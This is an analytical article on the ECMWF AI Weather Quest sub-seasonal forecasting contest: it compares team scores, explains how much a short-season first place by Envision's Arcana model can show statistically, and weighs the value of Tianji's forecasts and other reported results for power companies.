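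For DJF 2025, ECMWF named the seven teams above climatology. Besides MicroEnsemble, LP, AIFS and CMAandFDU, they were UWAtmos (the University of Washington, NVIDIA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences), the Climate Modeling Alliance and an anonymous team called scienceAI. LP's webinar slides give its RPSS for that season beside that of ECMWF's dynamical model:

| | LP, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | LP, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
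|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Average | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

The last row averages the other three. Even the top-ranked scores are small. LP placed second in week 3 with 0.067 and third in week 4 with 0.035. The four teams ranked between LP and climatology in week 4 must all have scored between 0 and 0.035.

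MicroEnsemble ranked above LP in both windows, so its winning scores were higher than 0.067 and 0.035. ECMWF called the top of the table close, with MicroEnsemble "just above" LP. In the team's test for 2024, PoET alone averaged 0.109 in week 3 and 0.087 in week 4. MicroDuet may therefore have scored lower in the live contest than PoET did in the test, although one winter's scores are not directly comparable with a full year's.

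Precipitation usually has little influence on the overall ranking, but it accounted for about three-quarters of LP's lead over ECMWF's dynamical model in week 3. A simple change to the boundaries made a large difference for precipitation. LP was behind ECMWF's model on pressure in both windows.

The order changed in MAM 2026. ECMWF named CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers but did not give their places. It had listed teams roughly in order of rank in the two earlier seasons, so CMAandFDU probably led. MicroEnsemble was not on the list. The team said in its questionnaire that a problem with input data caused it to submit "sub-optimal forecasts" that season. Because a post-processing model depends on the quality of the forecasts it receives, MAM 2026 is weak evidence that other methods had overtaken MicroDuet.

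The year ended with JJA 2026, for which ECMWF posted no separate results announcement. CLINT presented at ECMWF's annual webinar alongside CMAandFDU and MicroEnsemble, so it probably stood out over the year or in the final season. ECMWF's *CLINT* lists staff of the French company The Climate Data Factory, the Italian climate research centre CMCC and the University of Alcalá in Spain among the team's members. The JJA leaderboard is a good starting point for judging the field that Arcana faced.

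### How the three types compared with ECMWF's dynamical model

After the winter season (DJF), ECMWF tested whether the best model of each type had beaten ECMWF's own dynamical model. It presented the comparison with the winter results, but the comparison covers all 26 rounds of the first two seasons.

The organisers used a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each week, they subtracted the dynamical model's RPSS from the AI model's, then ranked the differences by size. If the two models were equally good, the large differences should favour each model about equally often. The organisers called a result significant if differences this lopsided would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

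| Best model of its type | Temperature | Pressure | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-processing: MicroDuet | Significantly better | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| Data-driven: AIFShera | Not significantly better | Not significantly better | Significantly better |
| Hybrid: FengshunHybrid | Not significantly better | Not significantly better | Significantly better |

The results were the same for both windows. In their text, Talib and colleagues name FengshunAdjust as the best hybrid, but their chart shows FengshunHybrid as the best, which fits the team's own description of the two models.

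Precipitation is the easiest of the three variables on which to beat ECMWF's model. In the winter season, the model scored 0.013 in week 3 and −0.005 in week 4, so in week 4 a team could have beaten it by submitting 20% for every quintile. The success of AIFShera and FengshunHybrid with precipitation is therefore better evidence of weak dynamical forecasts than of strong AI models. The dynamical model is harder to beat on temperature and pressure, where it has skill, and MicroDuet was the only one of the three entries to do so.

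MicroDuet passed it with the help of that same dynamical model. The organisers concluded that very few AI models were significantly better than the leading dynamical systems, and that those few used dynamical forecasts as input. The conference abstract *Insights from the AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) calls for further development of both AI and dynamical forecasting. MicroEnsemble reports that in the winter season MicroDuet was the only entry to beat a combination of six centres' dynamical models for all three variables.

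AIFShera could be better or worse than ECMWF's dynamical model by a margin too small to detect in 26 weeks, so the test does not show that the two are equally good. But roughly matching a leading dynamical model is still an achievement for a data-driven model, since it uses far less computing power.

### What has changed since the winter

The comparison ended with the forecasts of early February 2026, and the field has changed since then. In March, Talib and colleagues took the rising scores as a sign that teams were refining their models, but ECMWF, after a later count, attributed most of the rise to new models. So the best evidence that data-driven forecasts have improved would come from new models, and Arcana could be one of them.

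Teams have also been working on the weaknesses that the first seasons exposed. CMAandFDU said in December 2025 that it wanted to start its forecasts from ECMWF's operational data instead of the delayed ERA5 data. Two of Arcana's three models already do this. If data-driven models had been losing several days of lead time to the delay, changing the starting data could raise their scores without any improvement in the networks.

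Dynamical forecasts have also become easier to obtain. ECMWF's forum has a topic from April 2026 on the availability of operational sub-seasonal forecasts in its data store. By mid-October, MicroEnsemble had started another topic on the forum, titled "Sharing our approach and code". SON 2026 was in its tenth round by then, and rivals could not have used the code to improve a qualifying entry that season because a team has to keep the same model throughout. They could use it from DJF 2026 onwards, and the leading method of the first two seasons may become a common starting point.

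In the questionnaires that ECMWF reviewed in August 2026, participants reported difficulties that included turning forecasts into well-calibrated probabilities, matching them to the quintile score, getting data in time and finding enough computing power. Several of these have little to do with network design, and a new entrant that handles them well can overtake teams with more sophisticated models.

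### What a first place for Arcana would add

Arcana's team describes its models as machine-learning-based prediction and mentions no dynamical forecast among their inputs. A first place for such a model would break the pattern of the first two seasons, when post-processing models won everything. It may not be the first such win, since CMAandFDU's best model in MAM 2026 could have been the data-driven FengshunAdjust. But Envision reports first places for temperature and pressure as well as precipitation, and the best data-driven model had not shown a significant advantage over ECMWF's dynamical model for temperature or pressure.

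How much Arcana's first place adds depends on two other rows of the leaderboard. One is MicroDuet's. If MicroEnsemble submitted every week with sound input data, Arcana ranked above a model that had beaten ECMWF's dynamical forecasts on every variable. If MicroEnsemble missed a round or had another data fault, the first place means less. The other is the unranked row for ECMWF's dynamical model, which may still have scored higher than Arcana, particularly for temperature or pressure.

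A clear lead over both would show that a network like Arcana can produce the forecast itself, from the starting state to week 4, at least as well as a corrected dynamical model. It would not show that forecasters can do without dynamical models, because Arcana was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF makes with one, and two of its versions start from ECMWF's operational estimate of the atmosphere, which also relies on one.

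It also would not make post-processing obsolete. MicroEnsemble designed PBC to correct forecasts from AI models as well as dynamical ones. If Arcana's forecasts contain recurring errors, another team could train a correction for them, and the best entry in a later season might be a post-processed data-driven model.

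## How much a first place can show

Some team has to come first every season, even if all the entrants are equally good. A first place is evidence of a better model only if the lead is large compared with the luck in the scores. To judge that, we need to know the size of the lead, how much it varies from week to week, and how many weeks of weather it covers. The Chinese announcement doesn't give the size of the lead, so the worked examples below use illustrative numbers.

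### Comparing two models week by week

A model's score changes a lot with the weather. Fahamu, the Kenyan team, listed its results for ten rounds of SON 2025 in ECMWF's awards slides. Its week-3 pressure score ranged from −0.132 to 0.204, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Fahamu ranked 11th in round 2 with an average of −0.438 over the three variables, but only 14th in round 9 with a better average of −0.304. Either round 9 was easier for everyone or the other teams had improved.

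All teams forecast the same weather, so much of this variation cancels when one model's weekly score is subtracted from another's:

*d*ₜ = RPSS(model A)ₜ − RPSS(model B)ₜ

The average of these differences is A's lead. Its standard error, the typical size of the luck in that average, is

standard error = *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the weekly differences and *n* is the number of rounds. Suppose A leads by 0.005 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.015. If the weeks are independent, the lead looks like this:

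| Rounds | Standard error | Lead in standard errors | Chance of such a lead between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 13 | 0.0042 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 52 | 0.0021 | 2.4 | 1% |

The last column gives the chance that a model chosen in advance would lead an equally good rival by at least this much. Researchers often look for a lead of about two standard errors, which would take 36 rounds here, or almost three seasons. If A had a larger lead, of 0.02, it would be three standard errors ahead after five rounds.

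Pairing the weeks makes a large difference. Suppose each model's weekly score has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.955. The differences then have a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.05² × (1 − 0.955)) = 0.015

Ignoring the pairing would raise this figure to √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07, so the same lead after 13 rounds would be about 0.3 standard errors instead of 1.2.

A correlation that high is plausible for two corrections of the same dynamical forecast. Arcana and MicroDuet work in different ways, so their good and bad weeks may coincide less often. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.03, every lead in the table would be half as many standard errors.

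ECMWF compared models with the Wilcoxon test, but the announcement came after five rounds, too few for a two-sided test to reach the usual 5% threshold. If two models are equally good, five rounds can produce 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of wins and losses, and in two of them the same model wins every round. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%, which is what Arcana would have got by beating its closest rival in all five rounds.

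One or two rounds can also decide a short season. CMAandFDU reported that FengshunAdjust's pressure scores dropped sharply in two cases during SON 2025. If a model scores 0.2 below its usual level in two rounds, its pressure score falls by about 0.03 over 13 rounds and by 0.08 over five. The overall score falls by a third as much, which could still change the order at the top.

### Why 13 weeks are fewer than 13 tests

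The calculation above treats each week as a separate test, but neighbouring weeks are often alike, because an El Niño or a disturbed stratosphere affects several weeks in a row. A model that handles those conditions well may beat its rivals in every round until the conditions end.

If each week's difference has a correlation *r* with that of the week before, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, a common approximation for the number of independent weeks is

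*n* × (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

With *r* = 0.3, 13 rounds carry about as much information as 7 independent ones, and 52 rounds about as much as 28. This lowers the lead in the table to 0.5 standard errors after five rounds, 0.9 after 13 and 1.8 after 52.

The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and the true figure will differ between pairs of models. Fahamu's temperature scores give a rough idea of how hard it is to measure. The correlation between neighbouring rounds is only about 0.2, even though the scores seem to fall into two spells, averaging −0.12 over the first five rounds Fahamu listed and 0.02 over the last five. That estimate rests on just eight pairs of rounds, and it describes a single model. The differences between two models' scores may be less correlated, because subtraction removes the effects that both models share.

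The two forecast windows do not double the evidence either, because they cover mostly the same weeks of weather, seen from different distances.

Correlation also affects the comparison by Talib and colleagues, who tested three AI models against ECMWF's dynamical model over 26 rounds. A Wilcoxon test assumes the weeks are independent, so it finds significant differences too often when they are positively correlated. The organisers had also picked the best model of each type using results from the same seasons, which favours lucky models. Even so, chance alone is a poor explanation for the results. Ten of the 18 tests (three models, three variables and two windows) were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance.

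### Does the lead depend on the season?

More rounds reduce the effect of luck within a season, but they can't show how a model would do in a different season. ECMWF has found especially high skill during the current ENSO event. All the entrants can benefit from the event, but the models that have learned the Pacific's influence best will gain the most. If this explains Arcana's lead, the lead might shrink once the Pacific returns to normal. Because all 13 weeks fell during one ENSO event, they count as little more than one test when judging how well a model does across seasons.

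Researchers call periods of unusually high predictability "windows of opportunity". *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022), which introduced a forerunner of MicroEnsemble's method, identified such windows in the United States from the climate conditions at the time. The same approach could show whether Arcana outperforms its rivals in general or mainly in certain conditions, but the approach needs years of forecasts.

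A full year in the Quest would cover each season once, but it might not test the same model throughout, because ECMWF encourages teams to improve their models between seasons. The rules identify a model by its name. According to ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 4 Summary of Results* (2025), the board asked before the contest opened how to define the "same model" in practice when teams are supposed to keep developing theirs. A good 52-week record may therefore be stronger evidence about a team than about any one version of its model.

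### The luck of having many entrants

The table of standard errors compares two models chosen in advance. A leader is known only after the scores are in, and the more teams there are, the more luck is likely to have raised the top score. Among 18 equally good teams with independent luck, the leader's score will on average be 1.8 standard deviations above what their skill alone would produce. With the numbers used earlier, that is about 0.009 after five rounds and 0.005 after 13. A leader's score therefore tends to overstate its skill, and it will often fall later even if the model does not change.

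Each of those 18 teams has a 1 in 18 chance of first place, or 5.6%. A team improves its chances by entering more models, because ECMWF ranks each team by its best one. If one team enters three independent models and the other 17 enter one each, that team has 3 of the 20 models and a 15% chance of first place.

Real models from one team are less independent than that. They usually share training data, code and many design choices, so they tend to do well or badly in the same weeks. If all three models were identical, the chance would go back to 5.6%, the same as with one model. Arcana's three models share an architecture and training data, according to ECMWF's team page, so they are probably closer to identical than to independent.

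Arcana's rivals can also enter three models, and MicroEnsemble, CMAandFDU and AIFS all did. In the winter season, 37 teams entered 66 models, or about 1.8 each. If 17 rivals had 1.8 independent models each, a team with three would have about a 9% chance of coming first by luck. So multiple entries give Arcana a small advantage at most, and none over rivals that also enter three.

The assumption that all 18 teams were equally good matters more. Four rounds into SON 2025, the organiser Josh noted in *Competition week 4 leaderboards are out* that poor precipitation forecasts were dragging down several teams' averages, with some precipitation scores below −1. A team with a precipitation score of −1 would need to average 0.5 on the other two variables to match climatology. No team comes close to that, so such a team can't win by luck. In the winter season, only seven of the 18 qualifying teams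 beat climatology. If only those seven had a real chance and they were equally good, each had a 1 in 7 chance of winning. So unless most of the field was strong, Envision's phrase "nearly 20 teams" makes the contest sound harder to win than it may have been.

### Why three variables are better than one

If 18 equally good teams compete for a single variable, one of them is certain to win it. It is much less likely that the same team will win all three. If luck with temperature, pressure and precipitation were independent, the chance that some team would win all three is

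18 × (1/18)³ = 1/324

If seven equally skilled contenders competed in three independent rankings, the chance that one of them would come first in all three would be 1 in 49. By this reasoning, Envision's report of three separate first places is much stronger evidence of skill than the overall rank alone.

However, the three results are not fully independent. A long spell of high pressure over land in summer is usually dry and often hot, so a model that forecasts pressure well is more likely to forecast rainfall and temperature well too. All three forecasts also come from the same starting data and perhaps the same ensemble. The true odds are somewhere between 1 in 324 and certainty, probably nearer 1 in 324, because good entries often do well on one variable and badly on another, as LP did in the winter season.

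Multiple entries matter more here because a team can win each variable with a different model. If a team enters three independent models against 17 teams with one each, its chance of winning all three variables by luck rises from 1 in 5,832 to (3/20)³, or about 1 in 300. It is therefore worth checking whether one Arcana model holds all the first places, which would be evidence that a single model is good at everything the Quest scores.

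Skill can produce such a result, as MicroEnsemble showed in SON 2025. The team's overall win the following season is valuable evidence of skill because it came in new weather, after the team had already stood out in the first season.

### What happened to earlier leaders

The Quest's clearest case of a lost lead is CLINT's. On 24 March 2026, ECMWF announced that CLINT was leading for week 3 on the first MAM table, which by the contest calendar covered one round. ECMWF did not name CLINT among the top scorers at the end of the season. The winning model was CMAandFDU's FengshunHybrid, according to the abstract of a talk listed by WMO (2026).

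CLINT was a good entrant, though not the best, and its early lead was not pure luck. Its team reports that it later reached the top five, mainly by correcting the bias in ECMWF's ensemble and combining forecasts from several starting dates. The team added its own AI model only in the last two weeks of the first year.

CMAandFDU provides a less complete case. According to the same abstract, FengshunAdjust was leading JJA 2026 partway through the season. That makes it somewhat less likely that Arcana won JJA and adds to the other signs that Envision was announcing a lead in SON 2026. The final JJA leaderboard shows whether FengshunAdjust finished first.

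Five rounds are better than CLINT's one, but a lead can survive for a reason that has nothing to do with skill. The early rounds stay in the season's score. If two models are equally good and their weekly differences are independent, the chance that the leader after *m* of 13 rounds also finishes ahead is

½ + arcsin(√(*m*/13)) / π

This is 59% after one round, 71% after five and 91% after twelve. So if Arcana still leads in December, the final table will include some of the same evidence Envision had in October.

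The rounds scored since the announcement are a cleaner test. A company can choose when to announce a first place, and several teams may lead at some point in a season that only one can win. Envision could not have chosen its moment by looking at scores that did not yet exist. If a model's season score was *a* after five rounds and is *b* after *n* rounds, its score for the later rounds alone is approximately

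(*n* × *b* − 5 × *a*) / (*n* − 5)

For example, a model whose score fell from 0.070 after five rounds to 0.062 after twelve scored about 0.056 in the last seven. It may still be in first place, but a rival that scored 0.060 in those seven rounds forecast the new weather better. The formula is approximate because climatology's RPS differs slightly from round to round.

### Why a real-time contest is still worth more

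A developer who tests a model on past years can produce far more data, but has many ways to make the result look too good. The most obvious is to test the model on years it was trained on. ECMWF trained AIFSgaia on data up to 2024, so a good forecast for a week in 2023 could partly reflect memorization. A team might also leak information less directly, by using the test years to set its quintile boundaries or to decide how strongly to correct a bias.

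Choosing among versions has a similar effect. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a model that are all equally good, tests them on the same past year and publishes the best result. If luck in that year has a standard deviation of 0.003, the chosen version will look about 0.007 better than it is. This happens even when nobody cheats, and readers usually don't know how many versions a team tried.

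Teams in the Quest submit forecasts before the weather that decides the score has happened, so that weather cannot be in the training data. They also can't drop a bad week without losing their place on the season table. They can still submit up to three models, but the leaderboard shows them all. These strong protections apply to Arcana's first place, however short the period was.

The organisers rely on some trust. They can't fully check that teams respect the data cut-off, and ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026) mentions that teams could send missing forecasts by email. A few days' delay would give only a small advantage in a forecast for week 3 or 4, but the possibility is another reason to prefer a record of many rounds.

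Past data are better than a live season for testing whether a model is good in all kinds of weather. Guan and colleagues tested PBC on the years 2016 to 2024, about 470 weeks. If the weeks were independent, a lead of 0.005 with a weekly standard deviation of 0.015 would be about seven standard errors over that period. According to the team's abstract for the September webinar, PBC improved the corrected ECMWF forecast for 91% of pressure targets, 92% of temperature targets and 98% of precipitation targets. MicroEnsemble has both this long test on past years and wins in two live seasons. Arcana's team reported no publications when ECMWF asked, so the Quest is the main public test of its models.

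### Checks anyone can run

The leaderboards, the forecast files and the scoring code are all public. The first three checks below need only a browser and a spreadsheet.

1. **Compare the weekly scores.** The graph beside each table plots up to ten models at once and gives a model's score for a round when the reader points at it. ECMWF's guide warns that scores below −1 are not visible, so a gap in a line doesn't always mean a missed round. A reader can copy the scores of Arcana's best model and of MicroDuet or FengshunAdjust into two columns, subtract them, and work out the average and its standard error. It also helps to remove Arcana's best round. If the lead disappears, it depended on a single week.

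2. **Separate the rounds before and after the announcement.** For SON 2026, rounds 1 to 5 are the ones that Envision could have seen on 21 October. A lead of similar size in the later rounds would be good evidence of skill, even if it were too small to be significant by itself.

3. **Look at the regions.** In its regional spreadsheets, ECMWF divides the world into five bands of latitude and six continental areas, and it updates the scores after each round. A global lead that comes almost entirely from the tropics may reflect the current ENSO event, while a lead in most regions is harder to explain by one weather pattern. The advisory board wanted a warning of this kind beside the leaderboards, and ECMWF drafted one in January stating that a globally averaged RPSS doesn't reflect performance across regions or uses.

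4. **Compare Arcana's three models with one another.** This requires the forecast files. If the three models give nearly the same probabilities at most grid points, they are in effect one entry. If they differ a lot, Arcana had three real chances.

5. **Look for a fixed lean towards warmth.** To see how much a model gains from the warming climate alone, a reader can average its temperature probabilities over all rounds and places, then score that unchanging average as if it were a forecast. The part of the model's score that remains above it comes from telling one week or place from another.

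6. **Recalculate the official score.** ECMWF's scripts compare the files with ERA5T, as the contestant Liu did for the dynamical model. Someone who wants a tougher test can resample the season in blocks of three or four neighbouring rounds, which keeps the correlation between weeks. If Arcana loses its lead in a large share of the resampled seasons, the ranking is fragile.

ECMWF releases the files under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. It stores them by team and starting date, with one file per variable and window. For example, a week-3 pressure forecast from the fifth round of SON 2026 would be called `mslp_20260910_p1_Arcana_ArcanaSpherical.nc`.

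The files for JJA 2026 were due out on 14 September. Those for SON 2026 may take longer. ECMWF promised that in "future periods" it would publish forecasts as soon as submissions close, but it also said that the website would work as before during the bridge period. The Arcana page still gives the old rule that files come out only after a full season has been scored. If that rule applies, the SON files should follow the last scores on 11 December, probably on Monday 14 December.

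## What the result says about Tianji's use in power systems

Power companies make most of their weather-dependent decisions no more than a few days ahead. The Quest tests forecasts for days 19 to 32, so Tianji's first place is relevant to the smaller number of decisions they must make weeks ahead.

Demand is one reason to look that far ahead. Where many people have air conditioning or electric heating, a very hot or cold week can push demand close to what power stations can supply. With three weeks' warning, a grid operator can postpone work on a power line or ask a generator to delay a planned shutdown. A long calm spell threatens supply, especially in a cold, dark month, but a calm week is ideal for maintaining wind turbines. Stopping them for repairs loses little output, and cranes can't safely lift blades in strong wind. The owner has to book the crane and crew well in advance, so an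 early forecast helps.

Some storage and trading decisions also fall in this range. A hydropower operator who expects a wet month can release reservoir water early and sell the power, instead of spilling the water later. A company that sells next month's output in advance commits to a price before it knows how much its wind farms will produce.

Daily operation needs shorter-range forecasts. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of use cases from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a forecasting system that the generating company China Huadian developed with Huawei. The system is meant to support grid stability, improve trading and reduce the penalties producers pay for inaccurate forecasts. Such penalties usually concern output over the next few hours or days.

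### What a forecast is worth in money

Suppose a utility can reserve backup power for a particular week a month ahead. The reserve costs 20 and a shortage without it costs 100, so, as with the town's road salt, buying pays off when the risk is high enough, here above 20%. Suppose also that shortages occur in 20% of such weeks.

| What the utility knows | What it does | Expected cost per week |
|---|---|---|
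| Climatology: the risk is always 20% | Buying and not buying cost the same | 20 |
| A forecast of 30% in half the weeks and 10% in the rest, right on average | Buys at 30%, takes the risk at 10% | ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 |
| Exactly which weeks will have a shortage | Buys only for those weeks | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

The forecast saves 5 of the 16 that perfect knowledge would save, or 31%. Forecasters call this fraction the relative economic value, and Google's *WeatherNext evaluations* lists it among the measures for judging probability forecasts of extreme weather. The same forecast has a Brier skill score of only 0.06. So forecasts with small scores, like those at the top of the Quest's tables, can save some users a good deal of money.

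The saving depends on the price of the reserve. At a price of 15 or 25, the forecast saves 2.5 a week. It saves nothing at 10 or less, where the utility may as well buy every time, or at 30 or more, where the utility may as well never buy.

The forecast also has to be calibrated. If it gives risks of 30% and 10% when the true risks are 22% and 18%, it correctly identifies which weeks are riskier. But a utility that can buy the reserve for 15 would pay 16.5 on average by following the forecast, compared with 15 by buying every week.

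A narrow lead over another good forecast is worth much less than the improvement over climatology. In the original example, a calibrated forecast with a skill score 0.005 higher would give risks of about 30.4% and 9.6%, and the utility's expected cost would fall from 15 to 14.8.

### What the Quest leaves out

Of the Quest's three variables, temperature is the most useful to a power company, and precipitation matters for hydropower. Pressure is an indirect guide to wind, which generally blows harder where pressure changes more over a given distance. But the contest doesn't score wind at turbine hub height, around 100 metres above the ground, or the sunlight that reaches a solar panel. The second year adds the MJO and tropical storms but still doesn't score either of these.

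A weekly average leaves out much of what determines wind power. Until a turbine reaches its maximum output, the energy available to it rises with roughly the cube of the wind speed. Wind that blows at 4 metres per second for half the week and 12 for the other half has the same average speed as a steady 8, but the average of the cubes is 896 instead of 512, so 75% more energy is available. Solar power has a similar problem, since a dry week can be bright or overcast.

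The Quest's grid is also coarse. At the equator, each point represents nearly 28,000 square kilometres, almost the area of Belgium, while a wind farm may occupy a single ridge. The Quest weights points by area, regardless of how much electricity people use there, so for temperature a point in the Sahara counts as much as one at the same latitude in southern China. An operator may be planning for the hottest week in ten years, but the contest groups that week with all others in the warmest fifth.

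Forecasting for a single site takes skills that would not help much in the Quest, as a competition that Envision ran with Tsinghua students shows. According to 财经网's *“远景天机”×清华首届新能源功率预测挑战赛落幕* (2026), a company publicity piece from 2 December, 14 teams had 36 hours to forecast the power of 18 real wind farms in six provinces. In the main track, worth half the marks, they forecast the same day's output. In another, they had only three months of records for a new wind farm and could fill the gap with data from its neighbours.

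Envision could test the connection directly by publishing its week-3 and week-4 forecasts of wind at 100 metres and sunlight at the ground in advance. ERA5 includes both, so the company could score the forecasts with the Quest's method. Forecasts of a whole region's wind output would be a better test, because grid operators need them and local errors partly cancel across a region.

### Tianji's other results

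Envision cites four other tests besides the Quest.

| Test | What it covers | Lead time | Rivals | Result that Envision reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherBench 2 | Global weather, using past data | Up to 15 days | Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Huawei and others | In the leading group with Google |
| China's national demonstration programme for AI forecast models | Weather, single-value forecasts | Not stated, probably up to 15 days | More than 20 models and providers | First in the running table |
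| State Grid contest | Electricity demand | Not stated | Not named | First since the start in June 2026 |
| China Southern Power Grid contest | Electricity demand | Not stated | Not named | First in June 2026, with 132.34 points |

Google Research and ECMWF developed WeatherBench 2 as a common standard for AI weather models. It supplies past weather data and free scoring code, so developers can test a model on their own computers. According to Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* site, the current focus is on forecasts 1 to 15 days ahead, with longer ranges to be explored later. The longest of these forecasts ends four days before the Quest's first window begins. By then the starting state of the atmosphere has lost most of its predictive value, so a good score on one test is weak evidence that a model will do well on the other.

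Envision's description of this result has changed. The headline of the September article on 中金在线 ranks Tianji first in the world, but the text places it in a first tier with Google's WeatherNext 2, ahead of Google on measures such as wind speed and precipitation. The October announcement, also on 中金在线, places Tianji in the first tier and roughly level with Google's best model. The October wording is the one to use. Google says on its site that no single metric captures forecast performance, and it presents scorecards for many quantities instead of one overall ranking. Envision's published chart uses darker blue for better scores, and the "first tier" appears to be the company's own reading of the colours.

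Whether the models made the same kind of forecast matters too. A common measure on WeatherBench 2 is root mean square error. The average of a large ensemble can have an error up to 29% lower than a single realistic run from the same model once the details of the weather have become unpredictable. Envision's articles don't say which kind of forecast Tianji supplied.

The Chinese programme is closer to the Quest because it tests models as new weather arrives. The China Meteorological Administration ran a first trial with more than a dozen models. The Star's *Huawei’s AI weather model among top performers in China tests* (2025) reports that the best would get priority for use in provincial weather offices and for access to official data. Rankings changed quickly. Huawei's Pangu-Weather rose from seventh in January 2025 to second in May.

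*“精”益求精！第二届AI气象预报模型示范计划在雄安启动* (赵广立, 2026) reports that a second programme began on 5 June 2026, with separate sections for forecasts of the next three hours, up to 15 days, and 15 to 60 days. It also assesses ensembles for the first time. Envision's October announcement claims first place in the "deterministic" track, where each forecast is a single value without probabilities. This track is probably in the section for up to 15 days. The section for 15 to 60 days covers the Quest's range, so a good result there would support Arcana's first place much more directly, but Envision hasn't reported one. The ranking is updated continually, so it could have changed since the announcement.

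### The electricity demand contests

Both grid contests are closer to Envision's business than the Quest is, because they score a quantity that power companies use every day. State Grid runs most of China's electricity network, and China Southern Power Grid covers five southern provinces and regions, including Guangdong. According to the September article on 新浪网, a forecast that is too high makes the operator pay for reserves it doesn't need, and one that is too low puts supply at risk.

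Electricity demand depends on more than the weather. According to the same article, 35°C has a different effect on an ordinary working day, during the Spring Festival and on the fifth day of a heatwave. Humidity, industrial production and holidays also matter. A winning entry therefore needs a good model of how people and factories use electricity. A company could win with an excellent demand model and an average weather model, so we can't tell from the result how much Tianji's weather forecasts contributed.

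The best-documented score is 132.34 points on Southern Grid's table for June 2026. 金融界's *远景天机大模型132.34分登顶南网AI竞赛，领先第二名3.82分，能源AI布局提速* (2026) puts the lead over second place at 3.82 points. According to its disclaimer, AI generated the article from third-party data, so the margin needs checking against Southern Grid's own table. 中金在线 reports the same total but not the margin. It reports that Envision led by more than 20 points in important provinces such as Guangdong, while 新浪网 reports a lead of 10 to 20 points for Guangdong and Shenzhen. The points aren't a simple percentage, since the total is above 100, and without the scoring formula none of these figures can be converted into megawatts or money.

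Both September articles also say Tianji was more than 98% accurate in Hubei, Jiangxi, Henan and Hunan. Demand is fairly regular, so even a simple forecast can be very accurate. If a province's demand typically changes by 3% from one working day to the next, a forecaster who repeats yesterday's figure is about 97% accurate. It is more useful to compare Tianji with that simple forecast or with the grid operator's existing system.

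### The two 30% figures

In the October announcement, Envision says that Tianji has cut errors in short-range forecasts of wind speed and solar radiation by 30% in "key regions" and helped raise the accuracy of renewable power forecasts by more than 30%. It gives no baseline, list of sites or test period for either figure. The first figure is for short-range forecasts, so the Quest can't confirm it.

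Envision's 30% figure is hard to take literally as a rise in accuracy, because it is possible only if the old forecasts were less than 77% accurate. For comparison, *Wind Power Forecasting Based on Large Time Series Model* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 86.57% for "ultra short term" wind power forecasts and 77.59% for "short term" ones. Raising even the lower accuracy by 30% would give 100.9%, and adding 30 percentage points would give 107.6%.

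Envision more likely means that the error fell by 30%. Starting from an accuracy of 77.59%, that would reduce the error from 22.4 to 15.7 points and raise the accuracy to about 84%. This would be a valuable gain, but much smaller than a reader would expect from "accuracy up 30%". Both figures might then describe the same improvement, because cutting the wind error by 30% also cuts the power error by roughly 30%. Under the cube rule, a wind forecast that is 10% too high gives a power forecast about 33% too high, and one that is 7% too high gives a power forecast about 23% too high.

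How impressive that is depends on what Envision compared Tianji with. Suppose a global model's wind forecast for a hilltop is 1.5 metres per second too low on average, and its other errors, which vary from hour to hour, are typically also 1.5. The total error is

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 metres per second

Anyone with measurements from the site can remove the constant part, which leaves 1.5, a reduction of 29%. So Envision could reach almost 30% at such a site by using its wind farm data, without a better weather model. Its customers would still benefit, but to show that Tianji itself is better, Envision would have to compare it with a leading public forecast corrected using the same data.

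The September articles add that Envision's AI storage system raised sites' overall revenue by about 20% and the internal rate of return over a project's lifetime by about 8%. The second figure could be relative or in percentage points, so a project that returned 10% a year might now return 10.8% or 18%. The system also forecasts electricity prices and decides when to trade, so the weather model accounts for only part of any gain.

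### Dubhe, batteries and wind farms

Envision connects Tianji to its equipment through Dubhe, the energy model it launched internationally in January 2026 and calls Tianshu in Chinese. Dubhe is designed to coordinate generation, storage, grids and demand in real time, according to Zheng (2026) in *Green tech leader Envision unveils model to shape world's largest physical AI*. TMTPost's *Envision Group's Chairman Aims to Build Energy AI Foundation Model Bigger, Stronger* reports that Dubhe combines weather data with data from devices, grids and markets. This connection matters because weather forecasts are useful only when somebody acts on them. OneStop ESG reports on a similar effort, an AI model that links forecasts of water, wind and sunshine to power dispatching and trading.

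Most of the decisions Envision describes concern the next few hours or days. Dubhe runs the storage system at Carrington in the UK, which 新浪网 says will be able to supply 2.2 million homes for two hours when complete. Such a battery can fill and empty within a day, so a forecast for week 4 is almost no help in running it. The same is true of the combined wind and storage machine Envision presented in Beijing in October 2026, in which Tianji's forecasts of wind speed and direction guide both the turbine and the battery. At the company's hydrogen plant in Chifeng, Inner Mongolia, Peking University reports that the forecasting system also uses imaging sensors and wind speed radars, which help most with imminent weather. The plant's managers might still use a forecast for week 4 to schedule maintenance shutdowns.

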